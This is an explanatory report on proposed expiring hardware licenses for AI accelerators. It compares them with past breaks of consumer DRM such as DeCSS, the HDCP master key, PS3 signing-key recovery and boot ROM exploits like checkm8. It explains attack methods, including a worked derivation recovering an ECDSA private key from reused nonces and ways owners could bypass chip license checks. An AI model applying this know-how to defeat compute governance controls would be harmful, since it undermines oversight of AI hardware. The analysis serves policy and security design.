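# Expiring Licenses for AI Chips Compared with One-Time Unlocks of Consumer DRM

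## What an expiring license for an AI chip is, and why DRM is the comparison

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centers, is one example. An expiring license would be a signed message that lets one such chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtains another. The issuer is the party that signs the licenses, which could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of governments. The license period is how long one license lasts. A governed accelerator is a chip built or updated so that an outside party can set conditions on its use.

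Critics of expiring licenses point to digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that publishers and manufacturers put on films, games, phones and consoles to control what buyers do with them. People broke many of those locks once, and the locks stayed broken. If the licenses on AI chips failed the same way, they would be of little use to a government that relied on them.

### Control after the sale

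Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

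The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but those controls apply at the moment of sale, and it is hard to see what happens to the chips afterward. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one reported case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

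An expiring license would let the issuer keep some control over a chip after it has left the warehouse. Petrie (2024) writes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that stolen chips "would not function for long", and a smuggler would have to keep sending the regulator false applications. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop issuing licenses for them.

Some proponents would use expiring licenses to halt the training of large AI models, as well as to counter smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button": a national regulator or treaty body would set quotas of computation and could decline to renew them, which would stop training even on hardware already in place. The issuer would then be withholding licenses from lawful owners, including some of the richest companies in the world,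 and not just from a few illegal holders, so the lawful owners might also try to defeat the licensing.

### A file the chip reads

O'Gara and colleagues use "license" to mean a digital license that the chip itself reads. They explicitly distinguish it from an export license, the permit a government gives a company to ship goods abroad. In Petrie's example, the digital license is a small file with three entries: which chip it is for, a serial number, and how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. The example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

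A digital signature prevents an owner from forging such a file. The issuer has two very large, mathematically related numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of the license. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. If the owner changes a week's allowance to a year's, the signature no longer fits and the chip rejects the file.

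So the chip needs only the public key, and an attacker who takes it apart won't find the private key that signs licenses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, claims the same advantage for a later and more ambitious design. A player for encrypted films lacks this advantage because it must hold the key that decrypts the film.

An attacker may also try to bypass the license check itself. In the simplest designs, the check is part of the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, so an owner who could load firmware without the check would never need a license again. The usual defense is secure boot, in which the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up and runs nothing that lacks it. Secure boot alone doesn't block older firmware, which the manufacturer also signed and which may predate the license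 check. Chips can prevent a return to an earlier version, called a rollback, with a counter that only goes up and marks the oldest version they will accept. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from it that the chip already has the most important security features for a basic licensing system, though it is unclear how much secure memory the chip has left for recording used licenses.

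An issuer on another continent cannot see any of this, so it needs evidence through attestation, in which the chip collects facts about itself, such as its identity and firmware version, and signs the report. Here the chip does hold a secret, the private key it signs with, while the manufacturer keeps the matching public key on record. O'Gara and colleagues describe the danger for reports of a chip's location. An owner who can read the key out of one chip can load it onto another, and the second chip can then respond from somewhere else as if it were the first.

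### DRM and the one-time unlock

Suppose a publisher sells an encrypted film that plays only in an approved app, and one viewer extracts the decrypted film and posts it online. That file plays on any machine without permission from a server, and it will still play after the publisher fixes the app. This is a one-time unlock, a single break that permanently removes the restrictions on a copy, a device or a whole product line.

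The central difficulty for governed AI chips, as for DRM, is that the person holding the device may be the attacker. Most work on chip security protects the user's secrets from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that under governance "the users themselves could be attackers". Such an attacker can open the device, run it at abnormal voltages and ruin a few dozen chips, working in private for as long as necessary.

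The comparison is also weaker because an unlocked film can be copied, while unlocking a governed AI chip frees only that chip. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so a single unlocked chip is a tiny fraction of what they use. The unlocking method, however, can spread as a film does. An attack that, once found, works on every device of the same design is called a class break, and for AI chips it matters far more than the unlocking of any single device.

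### Where the proposal came from

Expiring licenses for AI chips entered the policy debate through two reports published in January 2024. The first, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current "operating license". The report compares this to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, so the comparison with commercial copy protection comes from proponents as well as critics. It also suggests that early versions could tie the chip's operating license to the terms of an export license. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate hardware security.

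The second report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, named the idea "offline licensing". The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because a license is a file that can be delivered on a memory stick. The RAND scheme has three parts: the license, a meter that counts the work done and reduces the usage allowance (the work the chip may still do), and a throttle that acts when the allowance is gone. The throttle need not stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that an unlicensed GPU in the RAND scheme falls back to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of Intel's chips, is a commercial precedent.

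No AI chip on sale appears to require an expiring license from a government, since in April 2026 Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The measure closest to becoming law is a different one, the Chip Security Act. It was before the US Congress in November 2026 and would require location checks on exported chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

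### The dispute

In April 2024 the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) critiqued both reports. Rohlf wrote that the idea sounds like DRM because it is "conceptually very similar in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation", and concluded that the mechanism, whether built in hardware or software, "must be near perfect to provide long term value".

Rohlf argues that a hostile state can acquire many chips, extract the firmware and search it for flaws, and that it will also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. It will spend much more on this than anyone spends on unlocking phones. Rohlf is therefore only partly reassured by the security module in Apple's iPhone, which the CNAS report cites and which has largely resisted attack. A designer should assume that the attacker will find any flaw that exists, but the cost of exploiting it depends on the flaw.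 If every chip has the same programming error, and the error lets attackers run their own code, then after they unlock the first chip, unlocking the ten-thousandth costs almost nothing. If they must instead use custom laboratory equipment to extract a different key from each chip, the cost grows with the number of chips. Rohlf regards a cost that grows this way as the minimum a designer should accept.

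The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 design is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and the design aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. At 10,000 chips, the project could spend about $100,000 on each, so an attack that has to be repeated on every chip would need to cost more than that to exceed the budget.

Proponents mostly accept the high standard. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which describes a related design with a compliance processor on the device, requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" short of destroying the device. CNAS concedes that makers of commercial security features do not usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Where proponents do resist, they argue that the standard should depend on the attacker. If the owner wants to avoid being caught and inspectors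 visit occasionally, CNAS argues, it could be enough that tampering leaves marks nobody can remove. Ansari takes the same view and draws a comparison with nuclear inspections. Rohlf's demand for near perfection therefore applies most to chips smuggled into a hostile country, where no inspector will see them, and less to chips covered by a treaty whose members let inspectors in.

The proponents' more distinctive answer is that an expiring license fails closed, meaning that the chip stops when no permission arrives. Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which halts a train when the driver lets go. No regulator can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An expiring license needs no such signal, so hiding the chip, which would defeat a remote kill command, doesn't keep it running.

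Renewal might also give the issuer a way to repair flaws. A governed accelerator needs a new license periodically, and the issuer could require the latest firmware before granting it. The publisher in the example above has no such opportunity, because the film file never needs renewal. CNAS expects that users "would have no choice but to update to patched versions". Rohlf doubts that it would be so easy with the device in an adversary's hands. That doubt is well founded at least when the owner has already used a flaw to install firmware without the license check, because the issuer can no longer force an update by withholding the next license.

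The proponents' third reply is about the number of locks, though it is easy to confuse with the argument from renewal. Security engineers often say that a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this, because a designer can scatter thousands of small independent locks across a chip and the attacker must get past all of them without damaging it. This argument would hold just as well if each lock checked for permission only once in the chip's life. It also depends on the locks being different enough that one flaw does not open them all, so Petrie proposes putting several designs on the same chip.

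A chip fails closed only if its check still works. An attacker who deceives the issuer into granting a license has to do it again when that license expires, and may fail. An attacker who removes the check needs to succeed only once, however short the license period. Rohlf and the proponents therefore disagree about whether renewal makes the attacker's task a recurring one or a single break can still end the need for licenses, which is a narrower question than whether someone will break the chips. The answer may well differ for the check on the chip, the proof that a license is new, the issuer that signs it and the repairs that follow a break.

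## Why unlocks of consoles, phones and discs were permanent

A one-time unlock can apply to a copy, a device or a whole product line, and "permanent" means something different in each case. An unlocked copy, such as a decrypted film, plays on any machine, whatever later happens to the device it came from. An unlocked device keeps running software that its maker forbids, although the maker may still be able to patch other devices of the same model. A product line is permanently unlocked when anyone can unlock any unit, even an unopened one, and the maker can stop this only by changing the hardware.

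Many breaks were not permanent. *Breaking the console*, Prado's history of video game security, describes attackers who got into Sony's PlayStation 4 through its web browser and its networking code. Sony could close both routes with firmware updates. The breaks that lasted mostly had one of four causes: all the devices depended on one secret, somebody recovered a signing key, the flaw was in start-up code that nobody could rewrite, or the protected thing was itself information.

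### One secret behind every player

The film studios launched DVDs in early 1997 with an encryption system called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Any disc had to play in any approved player without contacting a server, so the disc and the player together had to contain everything needed for decryption. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) explains that each disc carried 409 encrypted copies of its own disc key, each locked with a different player key. A player held a few of these player keys and used one to unlock the matching copy of the disc key, which gave it access to the film.

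The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999) that the "global secret" in DVD encryption is a weakness, because anyone who extracts one key from one player can decrypt every DVD.

The DVD industry had a plan for leaked keys, according to a newsletter item that Assange (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *DVD cracks*. Each manufacturer had its own player key, and if that key leaked, the industry would press future discs without the copy of the disc key that it decrypted. That manufacturer's players would then fail on new films, while other manufacturers' players would still work. The item expressed doubt that the industry would ever dare do this to one of its own licensees.

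The plan could cope with a few leaks, but the attacks of autumn 1999 went much further. Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online took apart an approved software player and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The Register (1999) reported that the player's maker, Xing, had left its key unprotected, and that the group said it then found more than 170 others. The cipher was also weak. CSS keys are 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possibilities, but Stevenson found a shortcut that reduced the search to roughly 34 million steps. With it, an ordinary PC of the time could find a disc's key in under 18 seconds without knowing any player key. Stevenson's message *More on CSS* (1999), written that October, already mentions a "deluge" of player keys after an earlier attack.

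Leaving one manufacturer's key off new discs was now pointless. The industry would have had to disable all the keys, which the newsletter said would make every hardware player sold so far useless. More than five million American households owned a player by 2000, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), in which a federal court in New York ordered a hacker magazine to stop offering DeCSS. The court compared releasing the program to publishing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. A bank can change the combination, but the court warned that replacing CSS might make the existing players obsolete.

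High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, gives each device its own key. A device can reject any other whose key is on a blacklist. But all the device keys come from a single master key, and a few dozen device keys were enough to reconstruct it.

The master key is a table of numbers with 40 rows and 40 columns, which can be called A. A central authority gives each device a public list v, made up of twenty ones and twenty zeros, and a private list u of 40 large numbers. It computes the private list by multiplying the table by the public one:

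u = A × v

When two devices connect, they exchange public lists, and each combines its own private list with the other's public one. Because of the table, both calculations produce the same number, which the devices use as a shared key.

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed in 2001 why the table could not stay secret. The calculation is linear, meaning that it uses only addition and multiplication by known numbers. An attacker who extracts the private list from one device gets 40 linear equations about the table, which has 1,600 unknown entries. Forty devices give 1,600 equations, which a desktop computer can solve in seconds if the devices' public lists are different enough from one another. In simulations, 40 random devices were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time.

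An attacker did not even need to open the devices, because a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000. The authority was in effect selling large parts of its master secret to every customer. The designers told Crosby and colleagues that they had invented their own scheme instead of using established public-key cryptography because they wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates.

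In 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported within days that it was genuine. The people who published the key say in *The master key* (2024), the abstract of a 38C3 talk, that they derived it from public sources and cheap hardware, although news reports called it a leak. The 2001 paper had predicted roughly this.

The blacklist was now useless, since anyone with the master key could generate new device keys that were not on it. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned". Devices kept using it anyway. TechSpot quoted Intel as responding that a large installed base would keep using the system and that it could take legal action against anyone who sold devices to defeat it.

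### A signing key worked out from its signatures

Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3), released in 2006, used digital signatures to check that a program was genuine. Expiring licenses would also rely on digital signatures. The console did not contain Sony's private key, so nobody could get the key by opening one.

A group called fail0verflow got it from the signatures. bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, presented the method at a hacker conference in December 2010. Sony used a common signature scheme called ECDSA, and three numbers go into each signature:

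- e, which the signer computes from the software it is signing, and which anyone else can compute too
- k, the private key
- m, a random number that the signer must choose afresh for every signature and keep secret

The signature consists of two further numbers, R and S. R depends only on m, through a calculation that nobody can feasibly run backward. S ties everything together:

S = (e + kR) / m

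The arithmetic is modular, meaning results wrap around at a large public number, but the ordinary rules of algebra still apply. An outsider knows e, R and S but not k or m, and can't solve one equation for two unknowns. Collecting more signatures doesn't help, because each one adds a new m along with its equation.

Sony's software used the same m repeatedly. Two signatures with the same m also have the same R, so the mistake is visible to anyone who looks. The attacker then has two equations and still only two unknowns:

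S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting the second from the first removes the private key, because kR appears in both:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m

This gives m, and putting m back into the first equation gives k:

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

For example, suppose the private key is 7, the repeated random number m is 5 and R is 3. A program with e = 4 gets the signature value (4 + 21) / 5 = 5, and a program with e = 14 gets (14 + 21) / 5 = 7. The attacker divides the difference between the two values of e, 10, by the difference between the two signature values, 2, and finds that m is 5. The private key is then (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7.

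Lecture slides from TU Graz in Austria include the same derivation and a warning that similar tricks can work when the random numbers are different but related. The error may have come from programmers mistaking m for part of the key, rather than from a faulty random number generator. According to a comment quoted in Grieu's 2010 newsgroup thread, *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, each of Sony's signing keys had its own fixed m, which stayed the same across software versions.

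Four days after the talk, George Hotz, already known for unlocking iPhones, published a PS3 root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). With the key, anyone could sign a program that the console would accept as Sony's own. GamesIndustry.biz reported at the time that Sony would find this almost impossible to fix.

That was too pessimistic, although for a while every PS3 could be unlocked. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* describes how Sony recovered. Firmware version 3.60 introduced new encryption and blacklisted the signatures that fail0verflow's tools produced, and Sony changed a compromised key in newly built consoles. By late 2012, consoles with version 3.56 or later still couldn't run unofficial software, and only those whose owners had kept older firmware remained unlocked.

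Sony shut unlocked consoles out of its online network and encrypted new games with keys that the old firmware lacked. An unlocked PS3 could still play its existing games, but it could not play new ones until hackers began selling True Blue, a plug-in device that let the console run newer games they had decrypted and signed again.

Sony could recover only partly from a second release of PS3 keys, in 2012. The keys belonged to bootldr, a very early stage of the console's start-up that Sony could not replace in consoles it had already sold. In comments under Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked*, marcan, a member of fail0verflow, explained that Sony had permanently lost the ability to keep updates secret, because every old console had to be able to decrypt every future update, and anyone with the same keys could do so too. Sony could still make those consoles reject software it had not signed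 by re-establishing trust at the next start-up stage, which it could update. To defeat an up-to-date console, an owner would need to find another flaw or use special hardware to write to its memory directly.

Sony could rebuild its defenses only from the first replaceable part of the start-up process onward, which is why a break at the beginning of that process is so serious.

### Boot code that nobody can rewrite

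Secure boot is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before running it. Nothing checks the first piece, so manufacturers put it in the boot ROM, a read-only memory built into the chip. This prevents attackers from replacing the code, but it also prevents the manufacturer from fixing any mistake in it.

On September 27, 2019, a researcher who goes by axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones and iPads. It affected hundreds of millions of devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) noted that it was the first publicly released boot ROM attack since one for the iPhone 4 in 2010. Apple had already removed the flaw from its A12 and later chips, but it was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back*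 (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to a newer phone.

The checkm8 flaw in iPhones is permanent because Apple cannot patch it, so the whole product line stays open to attack. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) had to clarify that the attack does not alter a phone's boot ROM, because the word "permanent" had caused some confusion.

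The Nintendo Switch had a similar flaw. The console, released in 2017, used the Tegra X1, a chip from Nvidia, which also makes the H100. In 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin and a team called ReSwitched disclosed a mistake in the boot ROM code that handles USB connections in a recovery mode. The code did not properly limit how much data it accepted, so the excess could overwrite neighboring memory and give an attacker control before the chip had verified any signature. Prado writes that every Switch with the original chip is permanently vulnerable. Nintendo could fix the problem only in later consoles, with a revised chip.

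The attackers did not need to steal a key or break a cipher in either case, because their own code ran before the first check. Every chip of the same design contains the same boot ROM, so both attacks were class breaks.

Some boot ROMs go years without a publicly known break. Prado knows of no widely documented public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust, which its other checks depend on. An attack on the original Xbox One's boot ROM became public only in 2026, about thirteen years after the console went on sale. A governed accelerator that went unbroken for thirteen years would probably be obsolete by then.

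How long a device took to break is hard to interpret because it depends on how much anyone wanted to break it. The slides by bushing and colleagues list one day for the iPad, one month for Nintendo's Wii, 12 months for the Xbox 360 and four years for the PS3. But Sony at first let owners install Linux on the PS3, and the slides also give 12 months for the PS3 when counting from the date Sony withdrew that option. A chip that could be used to train powerful AI models would attract determined attackers from the start.

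### Unlocks that vanished at every restart

Jailbreaking a phone removes the maker's limits on software. An untethered jailbreak survives a restart, but with a tethered one the owner has to run the attack again after each restart, traditionally by connecting the phone to a computer. Checkm8 allows only tethered jailbreaks and requires the attacker to have the phone in hand, according to an interview that Schneier quotes in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*.

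The attack changes the contents of the phone's working memory, which are lost when the phone restarts. The unchanged boot ROM then checks the stored firmware as usual. To make an unlock last, the attacker must also store something that passes the checks at the next start. The PS3's signing key allowed this, because a console that trusted the key accepted altered firmware signed with it as genuine at every start.

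A tethered jailbreak lapses when the device restarts, so the attacker has to succeed again, which is a little like what license renewal is meant to require. In practice this was mostly a nuisance, because the flaw was the same after each restart. An attack that had worked once would work again, and a cheap device could repeat it. On the Switch, a small plug-in dongle could deliver the attack in place of a computer.

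Hobbyists had long automated such work. The original PlayStation of 1994 checked each disc for a special signal that ordinary CD writers could not reproduce. Within a year, dozens of designs existed for "modchips", small processors that owners soldered into the console to imitate the signal at each check. In 2011 two hackers released an attack on the Xbox 360 that briefly disturbed the processor during start-up so that it skipped a security check. An inexpensive add-on board could repeat the attack at every start. Microsoft could not fix the flaw in software and addressed it only in later versions of the console.

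Making an attacker repeat an attack is therefore not much of an obstacle by itself. Something has to be different the next time, such as the firmware or the message the attacker must produce. Otherwise the attacker works out the method once and then pays a few dollars per device for hardware that repeats it.

### A film that needs no further permission

CSS would have failed even with a strong cipher and well-hidden keys. Schneier argued that a software player must decrypt the film to show it, and another program on the same computer can then save the result. Putting both the decryption and the screen inside tamperproof hardware would help, but Schneier considered such hardware "largely a myth".

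In the New York case, an expert witness for the studios bought *Sleepless in Seattle* on DVD and decrypted it with DeCSS in 20 to 45 minutes. Decrypted films took up 4.3 gigabytes or more, which was awkward to send over the internet in 2000. A free compression program could reduce a film to about 650 megabytes with little visible loss, so that it fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar. The expert then found a stranger in a chat room and traded *Sleepless in Seattle* for a copy of *The Matrix*. The exchange took about six hours.

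Once one person had decrypted a DVD and shared the copy, others could watch the film without a player key or DeCSS. The copy would still play even if the flaw used to decrypt the disc were later fixed.

Games are a partial exception, because a copied PS3 game still needed an unlocked console. PS3 owners found that a publisher with new material to release has some power over people who have unlocked the old material. Pay television and Blu-ray companies used this power much more deliberately.

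### What carries over to an AI chip

An AI chip with an expiring license is valuable for the computation it has yet to do. Its owner can't extract a file that lets an ordinary computer do the same work, so there is no direct equivalent to permanently decrypting a film. The chip would still need a new license to keep running, regardless of how much work it had already done. But a trained AI model is a file, and an issuer that refuses to renew the license after training ends cannot take the model back.

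The other three causes can all carry over to AI chips. A shared secret is the easiest to avoid, because a chip needs only a public key to check a license. But a manufacturer could reintroduce one, for example by deriving every chip's attestation key from a single master key, as HDCP's authority did with its device keys. An attacker who recovered the master key could then impersonate any chip in the product line, and the issuer could no longer be sure which chip it was licensing.

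The PS3's failure was the signer's mistake, and renewal would give an issuer far more chances to repeat it. A million chips with weekly licenses would need about 52 million signatures a year. If the issuer used ECDSA and the random number repeated in just two of them, anyone who saw both could compute the key. Using another signature scheme is one way to reduce this risk. In the newsgroup thread about the PS3, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann called ECDSA "extremely brittle" and thought an older scheme, RSA, was more forgiving. Grieu had already pointed out in the thread that certain calculation errors can expose an RSA key too.

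Someone who recovered or stole the issuer's private key could sign a license for any amount of work, and the expiry date would no longer matter. If the chip kept the matching public key in firmware, the issuer could replace it with an update. If that key were in the boot ROM, an update could not replace it, and the issuer would be in Sony's position with bootldr.

A flaw in the boot ROM would carry over most directly to AI chips. The license check runs later in the start-up, so an attacker who controls the chip before then can remove it. Losing the unlock at every restart would do little to stop the owner of 10,000 chips, who could attach a device to each one to reapply it.

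Unlocks also stayed permanent partly for commercial reasons. The studios could have disabled every DVD player, and Sony every old PS3, but that would have punished millions of paying customers. An issuer of expiring licenses might be more ruthless, refusing to renew the license of any chip with a known flaw. That would stop the chips that still check their licenses, which would mostly belong to lawful owners, and leave the unlocked ones running.

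## How an AI chip checks, meters and enforces an expiring license

When an issuer stops renewing a chip's license, the chip has to detect that the license has run out and act on it. The RAND scheme does this with a license, a meter and a throttle, and an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. If the chip accepts forged licenses, the owner never runs out of them. If the meter stops counting, one license lasts forever, and if the throttle never acts, the chip works without a license.

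### Petrie's firmware design

The published designs differ mainly in where they put the parts that check, meter and enforce the license. In 2024 Petrie put all of them in firmware, because a manufacturer could then add them to chips it had already sold. Petrie aimed for the simplest version that could be in use within a year.

The license file contains a device ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles. Once secure boot has verified the firmware, the chip looks in its permanent storage for a license and makes four checks:

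- The device ID must match the chip's own. Otherwise an owner could run thousands of chips on one license.
- The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. This prevents a replay, in which the owner presents an old, valid license again as if it were new.
- The usage allowance must be a reasonable number, and in particular not a negative one. Careless software can misread a negative number as an enormous positive one.
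- The signature must fit both the text of the license and the issuer's public key. The public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the chip would not start.

If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computation until it receives a valid license. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID as used and then adds the license's clock cycles to its usage allowance. If the chip added the cycles first, an owner who could block the recording step would get the computation and still have an unused license.

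The meter reduces the allowance as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. The owner can store several in advance, so a working chip doesn't have to stop each time one runs out. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example license of 10^15 cycles would last:

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

That assumes the chip stays on. Any unused allowance is lost when the power goes off, so a chip that restarts after two days loses the remaining 4.8 days and needs a new license. Petrie accepts this waste because saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. The effect is the reverse of a tethered jailbreak, where a restart removes the unlock rather than the permission to run.

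The design depends on the firmware having no serious flaws. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on any chip whose rollback counter has not moved past it. The manufacturer can fix the flaw and ask owners to advance the counter, but owners already running chips without licenses can ignore the request.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months to develop and a more robust version about six. A license check looked simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because it does not have to distinguish mining from other work.

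### Counting time or counting work

A license can expire on a set date or after a set amount of work. A license with a set date expires even if the chip is unused, so hoarding licenses has little point, but the chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back. A license for a set amount of work needs only a counter, but owners can save these licenses for later. Ten saved licenses of the size in Petrie's example would keep a chip running for 68 days after the issuer stopped granting them. Petrie proposes that the issuer require attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before granting it more.

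Clock cycles are a compromise between the two. If the owner halves the chip's speed, the example license lasts 13.6 days instead of 6.8 but allows the same number of cycles. A cycle counter also keeps running while the chip waits for data, so it measures how long the chip has been on, adjusted for speed, and is a poor measure of how much useful arithmetic the chip has done. That was good enough for Petrie, who only wanted to turn chips on or off. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and a chip with several clocks could compare them to detect tampering.

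Counting the arithmetic itself would be closer to what a government cares about. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a meter could track, following Kulp's team:

| What the meter counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and training data |
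| Data sent between chips | Training or running a model across many chips |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is in use |

A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss work that an owner had rewritten to use integers, which is one reason to count several things. What the meter counts also affects which owners a license restricts. A limit on data sent between chips would mostly restrict people who connect many chips, and would hardly affect someone who uses one.

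Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption, and that a manufacturer could add logic to cap each one. Using these counters is probably the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging software and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

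Petrie considers several attacks that an owner could make after the license has passed its checks. One is to tamper with the meter, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the count. The chip could compare several readings, but this helps only if a mismatch has consequences, so Petrie would have the chip discard the rest of its allowance. An owner might also find a way to use the chip that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, so Petrie would tie that comparison to operations that the chip performs constantly and that are hard to disable. Petrie offers no general defense for the halting mechanism, because protecting it depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

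### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

As O'Gara and colleagues point out, secure boot is already an extreme kind of throttle. Petrie's firmware is nearly as strict. Under the RAND scheme's fallback to 1% of normal performance, a one-day calculation would take more than three months.

Leaving unlicensed chips 1% of their computing capacity makes mistakes less harmful, because a lawful owner whose license arrives late could still run diagnostics and small jobs. It also gives a smuggler very little, since 10,000 unlicensed chips would provide at most as much computation as 100 licensed ones. But a country with a million unlicensed chips would get the equivalent of 10,000 licensed ones, and Petrie's later design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of that many chips. An issuer facing an owner that large would have reason to prefer disabling unlicensed chips completely.

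A throttle could also slow a chip by degrees. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes how to do this on a GPU by restricting the memory that feeds the arithmetic circuits, rather than the circuits themselves, since a chip can calculate only as fast as its data arrives. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory that the whole chip shares. They reduce its size, delay each request to it or limit how often it responds. The fourth restricts access to the smaller "shared memory" inside each of the chip's cores.

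Ma and Forzani simulated the controls on an A100, Nvidia's data-center GPU before the H100. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut each resource to an eighth of normal or made the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Loss while reading a prompt | Loss while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
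| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |

A language model reads a prompt all at once and reuses the same data many times, so a small cache slows reading. It writes its answer one token at a time, with little other work to do during a delay, so delays slow writing more than reading. No single control slows both by much, so a license throttle would have to combine at least two.

The circuits would be small, with the largest needing about 10,700 flip-flops, which store one bit each, and the shared-memory control needing none. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The controls had much less effect on six programs unrelated to language models, apart from one physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

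This might suit an issuer that wants to restrict AI and leave scientific computing alone, but Ma and Forzani want to restrain an AI system that misbehaves while it is running. They assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, whereas an expiring license has to work against an owner who may try to. They also tested only running finished models, not training new ones. Even the deepest cuts in the table leave about 20% of normal performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 2,000 licensed ones. An owner might recover some of the loss by rewriting software to need less memory, but Ma and Forzani expect the gain to be small because the programs they tested already adapt to the resources available.

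Their throttle would need a license check from another design to trigger it. They mention Petrie's second design, from 2025, as an example of how a chip could verify a command to throttle.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

In Petrie's 2025 design, each of thousands of small locks, called security blocks, checks for a license independently, so there is no central decision about whether the chip may run. If a single piece of firmware made that decision, an attacker who could change it would control the whole chip.

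Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a nonce, a number used once, which the owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block verifies the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit, then increases its allowance. Each operation it permits reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls.

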